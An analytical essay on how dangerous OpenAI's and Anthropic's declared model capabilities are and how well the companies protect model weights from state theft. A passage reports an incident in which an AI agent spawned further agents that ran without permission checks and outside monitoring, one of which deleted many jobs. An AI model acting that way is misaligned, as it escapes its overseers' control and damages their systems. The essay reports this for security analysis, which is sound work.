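A foreign intelligence agency deciding whether stealing American model weights should be a top priority could start with what the developers have declared about their own models. By December 2026, OpenAI had declared that a model it sold had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking. Anthropic was treating its best models as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons, but denied that they could replace its own researchers or the scarce experts needed for novel weapons.

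### What the developers have declared

OpenAI has made the plainest statement about its own models. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High. By September, OpenAI (2026) was describing GPT-6 Astra in its system card as "our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability". Models at that level can break into well-defended systems without human direction.

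The table gives the latest public verdicts from OpenAI and Anthropic on each proposed line.

| Proposed line | Developer's verdict | Other views |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Crossed: Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as past CB-1 | The largest laboratory trial found no detectable difference, but it tested 2025 models |
| Help with novel weapons | Not crossed: Anthropic, "with some uncertainty" about Mythos 5.1 | Mowshowitz agrees about Mythos 5.2 but wants a clearer test; MCNAIR finds the evidence thin |
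| Offensive cyber capability | Crossed: OpenAI, on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has no formal threshold | The Commerce Department briefly restricted Mythos and Fable in June; some researchers think open models can do much of the same |
| Automated AI research | Not crossed: Anthropic, on Opus 5, and again in September on Mythos 5.1 | METR's tests of the September model were consistent with this, according to Anthropic |
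| Broad economic and military advantage | No verdict, because neither company has a threshold for it | Covino and Delaney already saw unreleased American models as a national security priority in 2025; Kapoor and colleagues expect slow institutions to limit the effects of any model |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, the ability that states most evidently want, so the company has no formal verdict on its models' hacking ability. ai.rud.is notes that hacking nevertheless drove more of the changes in the company's August *Risk Report* than any other subject. Mowshowitz finds the omission from the policy odd, though he understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough on its own. Anthropic still acted as if it had a threshold when it kept Mythos from general release.

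Whether today's models have crossed the line on novel weapons depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's earlier threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the threshold was whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and that Anthropic said its models could not. But in June Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That comes close to the old wording, although Anthropic did not say the uplift extended to weapons worse than COVID-19. The June statement is more useful than either threshold for judging a theft, because a thief would have the model without its safeguards.

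Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed one if it is obviously risky but technically falls short. If he is right, a company's verdict on whether its model has crossed a threshold partly reflects what the company thinks it should do next. He would prefer developers to honor the thresholds they announced, since that was the reason for announcing them.

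Anthropic is more definite about research. In September, it said its new model was "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and was speeding up the company's work in line with existing trends. In its more critical review from earlier in the year, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that the risk from automated R&D was low. But that review covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so METR's agreement does not extend to Mythos Preview or anything after it.

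The main doubt about the hacking line is whether a thief would gain much by stealing a model that has crossed it. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers thought smaller, cheaper open models might already be able to do much of what Mythos could. They cited work by the AI security firm AISLE on several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicized. This objection applies only under the relative-advantage test. It is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them, because the best open models were still well behind the closed ones at exploitation that summer.

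### Stronger models that are not for sale

Most of these verdicts concern models that customers can use. According to Axios, Anthropic's August report also described Model 2, which the company uses "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data but does not plan to release. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never intends to release.

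Mowshowitz calls Model 2 probably the best model in the world at the time. He quotes Anthropic's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. He suggests Anthropic may have kept it inside the company because it was too specialized to sell, too dangerous, or too likely to help competitors catch up.

Outsiders can't distill Model 2 because it isn't on the market. But Anthropic's staff rely on it for their work, so its weights have to be on running machines, where they are harder to protect than on the offline network that SL5 prescribes for idle weights.

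The public also learns about unreleased models late. A system card normally appears when a company releases a model, so Model 2 has none. Anthropic covers its internal models in its risk reports, which it said in February it expected to publish every three to six months. The August report describes Anthropic's models as of July 15, nearly five months before the encryption warning in December. The next report might not appear until February 2027, six months after the August one.

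OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has "broadly deployed", so it may have stronger models that it hasn't broadly deployed. At least one unreleased OpenAI model helped find the encryption weaknesses behind December's warning. The published verdicts are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of how capable a stolen model could be.

### How well the companies protect their weights

On December 4, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on RAND's security scale. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal, and Reuters could not independently verify the story. Level three should stop criminal groups without state backing but not skilled hackers working for a government.

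EconoTimes points out that the rating applies to the companies, not to individual models. The rating therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic guards Model 2 more closely than it guards a small, cheap model.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes two former American officials who criticized the companies. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said neither was fully at SL3, which she called "well below what you need" against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match their statements about risk. She said they could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

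Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outside reviewer may miss both secret protections and weaknesses that only an insider could find. The true level could therefore be higher or lower.

The reply does not affect the more important claim, that Anthropic could not stop a determined state, because the company had already conceded it. Its August *Risk Report* says that sophisticated insiders and state attackers using novel chains of zero-day exploits are "out of scope" for its current protections, and that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, is secure against them. According to Faisal, the company also said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to improve it. Anthropic and its critics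 still disagree about whether it has reached SL3.

According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten security controls. They include limits on how fast data can leave the network, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, and rules allowing only approved programs to run. Administrators of Anthropic's cloud systems must log in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted them and did not say which six. Publishing the caveats would help attackers, but without them the list is hard to judge.

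Two incidents in the same report show how a company can believe a control is working when it isn't. For eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous biology were off for all traffic from contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents, which ran without permission checks and outside the company's monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs.

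Neither incident involved stolen weights, and Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. But a careful spy would avoid deleting anything, so one working on the same machines might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, and more monitoring of the model's tool use. Encryption makes a copied file useless to a thief without the key, but ordinary systems have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a thief who controls those machines may still be able to copy them. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development of Critical models until the protections were sufficient. OpenAI presumably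 believes they now are, but if the reported rating is still accurate, they are not sufficient against the attackers most likely to want the model.

### The dispute over Anthropic's own standard

Critics had earlier questioned whether Anthropic met even its less demanding standard, ASL-3. In its May 2025 report on first implementing the standard, Anthropic described the security measures as protection against "non-state threat actors". In its policy, Anthropic promises that a model under the standard will be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and counts corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

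The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that those commitments must cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic depends on outside companies for computing, and some of their employees may be able to reach the machines that hold its weights. Those employees could also have a reason to copy the weights, because cloud companies can be Anthropic's competitors.

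A member of Anthropic's staff replied that they had the impression the company did meet the standard, including against partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights. Anthropic also pointed to a May 14, 2025 policy change that excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. The critic concluded that Anthropic must be treating senior executives at its cloud providers as sophisticated insiders, which few people would guess from reading the policy. The critic thought this could exclude tens to hundreds of people, depending on how many employees had authorized access.

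Another participant objected that the critic had not identified any weakness in the controls companies routinely use when their data is on someone else's machines. The objection is fair, because the post shows that some people have an opportunity and a motive, but not that any of them could get past those controls. The "probably" in its title is stronger than its evidence supports.

The dispute still matters for theft by states, because an intelligence agency does not need to defeat a cloud provider's security if it can recruit someone who works there. ASL-3 does not aim to stop an employee secretly working for a state, whichever side is right about the commercial spies.

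### Why protection trails capability

There are at least three possible reasons why companies that describe their models as dangerous don't protect them from theft by states. One is that the models became dangerous before the companies could build the necessary protection. Anthropic's statements support this, since it calls its security insufficient and says it is investing heavily. Strong security also takes years to build, so a company could be late even if it had taken the danger seriously from the start.

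Anthropic might need state-level protection (SL4) months before it finishes more general security work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. But it also considers it plausible that its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and its policy recommends SL4 at that point. The early 2027 date now looks somewhat early, because in September Anthropic still described its latest model as well below its own researchers.

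The roadmap also describes work on isolated networks, which are central to SL5. In May, Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had prototyped how its main work would run under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity it would lose. It gave less attention to the matching physical security but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic appears to be making progress on a difficult problem but to have started late.

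Another explanation is that the developers do not expect a theft by a state to be catastrophic. Anthropic rated all its main risks as low or very low in August, even though it admitted that a capable state could take its weights. It would have trouble defending both statements if it expected such a theft to be catastrophic, unless it thought an attempt was unlikely. In its 2025 reasoning for excluding targeted state attacks, Anthropic also assumed that its models would not make those states much more dangerous.

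This explanation fits known biological weapons best, because strong states already have the experts. It fits hacking less well. OpenAI has put Astra in its highest category, and the companies warned the public about their own models' discoveries in cryptography. The companies may still believe that a state would use such a model for espionage rather than mass destruction. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic harm, so a theft could be a serious strategic loss to the United States without counting as catastrophic.

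Competition is a third explanation. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access. Mehta reports that these measures could slow development, so a company that adopted them alone could fall behind its competitors. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends SL4 for the whole industry without promising to provide it unilaterally. The legal requirement Neuberger calls for would remove the disadvantage of acting alone.

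But the companies do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has postponed its next frontier training run until at least January 2027. These one-time delays show that competition does not prevent all restraint, but they do not show that a company would accept isolation, which would slow everyday work for as long as it lasted.

These explanations can all be partly true, and a company may skip different measures for different reasons. Several kinds of evidence would help show which explanation matters most.

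The most direct evidence would be a written estimate of what a particular kind of state could do with a company's best model without its safeguards. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected further testing to confirm its assumption about the states it had excluded. If it published such a test for Mythos 5.2 or Model 2, a finding of little gain would make its present security look like a reasoned choice, while a large gain would make the second explanation hard to defend.

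It would also help to know whether each company guards the weights of its strongest models more tightly than those of its older ones. A developer that feared the theft of its strongest models would probably do this, even if it couldn't yet reach SL4. A company-wide rating doesn't show that difference. Outside reviewers with access to internal systems could check whether it exists and publish the answer without describing the controls.

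Comparing security measures that barely disrupt research with those that disrupt it a lot would test the argument from competition. Requiring two people to approve a transfer of weights slows few researchers, while cutting research systems off from the internet affects nearly everyone. If a company has completed the less disruptive measures and neglected only the more disruptive ones, competition is a plausible reason. If it has left less disruptive measures unfinished, disbelief, poor management or a late start is a better explanation.

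Anthropic may already have some of the necessary figures from its prototype. If isolation slowed its research by 5%, it would lose about 18 days of progress over a year, which a company that truly feared a theft could probably accept. With a 40% slowdown, it would lose almost five months, enough for a close competitor to overtake it. Publishing the measured slowdown would reveal little to an attacker and would show how strong the competitive argument is.

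The companies' response to a proposed law would also test whether competition is what keeps them from reaching SL4. If it is, a developer should welcome a binding SL4 requirement that applies to all its competitors, perhaps with public money to help meet it. Anthropic has proposed mandatory security programs, which is mild evidence that competition matters, but its proposal did not say which models would need protection against states. A developer that opposed an SL4 requirement that applied to everyone would need another reason, such as doubt that SL4 is achievable or that its models are dangerous enough to need it.

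Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with the companies. If the companies then changed their plans quickly, that would show that ignorance of the threat had been part of the problem. Outsiders might see only the change in plans, because the assessments would remain secret.
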